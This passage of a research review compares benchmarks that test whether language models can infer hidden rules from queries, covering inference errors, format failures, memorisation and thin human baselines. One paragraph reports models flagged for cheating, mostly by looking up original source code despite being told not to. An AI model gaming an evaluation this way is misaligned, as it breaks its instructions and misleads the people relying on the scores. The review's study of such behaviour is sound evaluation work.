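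Models can also stop too soon when rebuilding whole programs. GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 calls per program, against a limit of 1,000 steps. It could hardly have explored a database or a video converter thoroughly with so few calls, even if each ran several commands. But making more calls didn't always lead to better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 475 calls per program and did worse than Claude Opus 4.7, which made 93.

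### Separating queries from conclusions

A success score alone can't show whether a solver failed because it chose poor queries or because it drew poor conclusions from the answers. To tell the two apart, researchers need to record more than the final answer or change what the solver receives. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded how each hypothesis related to the rule, and Geng and colleagues passed one run's queries to another. Wei and colleagues checked programs against the starting examples, which exposes some errors of inference. Yin and colleagues withheld the answers until the last turn, but their result fits both explanations. Wu and colleagues had to read transcripts to distinguish the two. The success rate in *Numberwang* and the pass rates in Yang and colleagues' paper don't distinguish them.

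In 2024, Banatt and colleagues counted repeated tests, which are always wasted, and found that DeepSeek-V2.5 repeated almost ten of its 27 tests in an average game. They also gave each model the tests and answers from other models' games, without the reasoning, and asked it to state the rule in one turn.

In the normal game, where models chose their own tests, o1-mini found 13 of the 50 rules and ChatGPT-4o found 11. When o1-mini was given ChatGPT-4o's tests, it found 19. ChatGPT-4o seems to have chosen better tests than o1-mini but drawn worse conclusions from them, though with only 50 rules, luck could explain the gap between 19 and either of the other scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the normal game with 14 rules, but its score fell more than other models' when it received its own tests without its reasoning. GPT-4o did worse in a similar swap in Geng and colleagues' study.

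### What a fixed list of examples isolates

Hua and colleagues remove the choice of queries and ensure that the examples are enough to identify the rule. Suppose a rule for strings of a's and b's changes an a to b when it comes directly after a b. The output for each letter depends only on that letter and the one before it. The rule changes `ba` to `bb` and leaves `a`, `b`, `aa`, `ab` and `bb` unchanged. These six input-output pairs show what happens to each letter at the start of a string, after an a and after a b, so only one rule of this kind fits them.

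The model is told in advance what kind of rule to look for, which letters can occur and how many of them matter at once. If it fails, the cause can't be poor queries, early stopping or examples that fit several permitted rules. The test can therefore detect poor inference, but not poor queries or early stopping.

In one of the harder settings, four letters matter at once, the alphabet has four letters, and each function consists of three rules. The study used ten functions of each of three types. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced all the examples for one function of the first type, one of the second and three of the third. The other five models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, did not do so for any function.

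These results from early 2025 are good evidence of poor inference, but the task also requires keeping track of many examples. A four-letter alphabet has 340 strings of one to four letters, and the models received twice the minimum set, or about 680 pairs for rules that depend on the input. A solver that makes 20 queries has only 20 pairs to track. Adding new examples beyond the minimum made performance much worse, while repeating the same examples did less harm. The new examples couldn't have made the rule ambiguous, so the models must have handled the larger set badly.

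The overall score also depends heavily on how Hua and colleagues weight the settings. On their leaderboard, the same o3-mini answers reproduce all the examples 5.7% of the time if the hardest settings get most of the weight, and 33.9% if the weights are more even.

### Supplying every answer

In one version of their games, Fan and colleagues gave the model the answer to every permitted query. In another, they gave a false answer to the model's second query and corrected it on the next turn. The table shows the success rates.

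| Model | Model chooses queries | Every answer supplied | One answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 46.3% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 54.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 70.8% | 57.6% |

Supplying every answer raised GPT-5.4's score by less than six percentage points and slightly lowered the scores of two other models. This suggests that the models failed mainly because they drew poor conclusions rather than because they chose poor queries, although a long list of answers may be harder to use than a few the model requested itself. The drop in scores after a correction also supports this explanation, because the models had the right information but often failed to revise what they had concluded from the false answer.

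In only 210 of the 474 games does the model have to infer a rule or pattern from examples. In the others, it has to find something else, such as the most likely cause of an outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved between 62% and 70% of the rule-finding games, depending on whether they involved sets, sequences, trees or graphs. A study of rule finding should use these figures instead of the overall score.

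### Failures that have nothing to do with the rule

Some failures fit none of the three explanations. In Fan and colleagues' games, a reply in the wrong format ends the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 316 games this way and only one by running out of turns. If these counts cover all 2,370 games (474 games at five difficulty levels each), format errors caused about half of its failures, and it solved about 86% of the games without a format error. For GPT-5.4, format errors caused about a tenth of the failures, so the gap in rule-finding ability between the two models may be larger than the gap between their scores.

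A model can also succeed without working out the rule from its queries. Yang and colleagues normally block internet access, but in one experiment they allowed it and told the models not to cheat. Nine AI judges read each run, and a majority flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Most of the flagged runs had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the true rates are uncertain.

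Even without cheating, a score may not reflect a single model working alone. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) uses the same program-rebuilding task but gives each AI worker reports from earlier ones. The prompt warns that the reports may be wrong and asks each worker to record what it discovers about the program's behaviour. Success therefore depends on both the quality of these reports and each worker's own queries.

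### Familiar rules and helpful names

Banatt and colleagues designed their benchmark to resist memorisation. Every game starts with the same instructions, so a model can't recognise a particular problem and recall its answer before making tests. But a model may still have learned in training which rules are common in such puzzles. One of the paper's examples is Wason's original rule, "increasing", which a model trained on descriptions of his experiment may well try early. Bertolazzi and colleagues used word categories instead of numbers for this reason.

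Familiarity didn't help the models of 2024 much. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found only 28% of Banatt and colleagues' rules. In another ten games, its guess was nearly right but failed on edge cases, such as "strictly increasing" for a rule that also allows equal numbers. These guesses earned no credit in the main score.

All 18 models that Wei and colleagues tested solved fewer Python functions without the names. The success rate of the strongest model, o3-mini, fell by only about a ninth, while that of Llama 3.2 3B fell by more than half, from 11.0% to 4.8%.

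This gap measures how much a name helps, not how much a model has memorised. A name like `is_palindrome` would help even a solver that had never seen the function. When the name is hidden, a model might still recognise a function from its outputs, because the functions come from public collections of programming problems that it may have seen in training.

Names can also make training look more effective than it is. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples from a stronger model that could see the hidden functions. Its success rate rose from 19.3% to 25.3% with names, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% without them. The training seems to have improved the model's use of names more than its ability to find a rule from inputs and outputs.

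Yin and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity by adding background knowledge to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 62% to 50% on easy circuits and rose from 31% to 39% on easy ciphers, and the other changes were small. They conclude that their benchmark measures reasoning rather than memorised knowledge, but this doesn't follow, because a model that already knows how a Vigenère cipher works gains little from reading about it. Comparing well-known ciphers with newly invented ones of similar complexity would be a better test.

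Fan and colleagues kept the structure of their games but changed the story, for example by turning graph nodes into patients in a contact network. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost between three and seven percentage points, depending on the difficulty, and Claude 4.5 lost between one and four. Qwen3-max gained slightly at the two hardest levels. A familiar story therefore has no consistent effect, but a score from one wording can be several points off.

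Familiarity is hardest to rule out for whole programs, since the source code of all 200 is public. Yang and colleagues tried to make copying from memory harder by requiring a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse, but the three GPT models each scored about four points higher. This is weak evidence either way, because a model can translate remembered code, and some models may write better programs in the new language.

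### How thin the human baselines are

A human baseline can come from a single person. Function Deduction, a test in OpenAI's public collection of evaluations, asks a solver to work out a hidden function by trying inputs. One of its builders recalled solving about 95% of the standard problems, with a limit of 20 turns and five minutes each. The same person reported that GPT-4 solved about half within 20 turns and o1-preview about 99%.

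Someone who helped build a test knows better than most people which functions to expect, so 95% is probably too high for people in general. The standard version also gives partial feedback on answers. On a harder version without that feedback, o1-preview again solved about 99%. The builder guessed that a person would score perhaps 70% on the harder version but had never tried it.

The 12 MIT students in Wu and colleagues' study are a better baseline, but they and the models answered in different forms, and this difference favours the models. The published error bars are narrower than usual because they show 50% confidence intervals, which miss the true value about half the time.

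Yin and colleagues claim that people are better than models at adapting their queries. Besides thin accuracy figures, their evidence includes an appendix that lists roughly how many turns people needed for ten functions. The appendix gives one turn for people and ten for models on a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount. But the models had to use ten turns, so the comparison doesn't show that people were more efficient.

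In eight of the ten cases, the human figure falls within the range that the appendix gives for the theoretical minimum. That would be remarkably good play, but the paper doesn't include the queries that would let readers check it. In a convincing comparison, people and models would have the same answer format, test inputs and freedom to stop, and the paper would report how many people took part and what queries they made.

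### Whether scores predict research ability

Wu and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the hidden-function test also tended to do better on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that involves no experiments. Both scores may therefore largely reflect general ability. Wu and colleagues take the rapid rise in scores over six months as a sign that research skills are rising sharply, but they also write that their test may correlate only weakly with real research. Its functions have no random variation, its experiments are simple, and its hypotheses are much tidier than those in science.

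To show that hidden-rule scores predict research ability, a study should compare models with similar general ability but different hidden-rule scores, because stronger models tend to do better at both the hidden-rule test and research. If the models with higher scores also chose better experiments in a real laboratory or found the causes of software faults with fewer trials, the test would be measuring something useful that GPQA Diamond misses.
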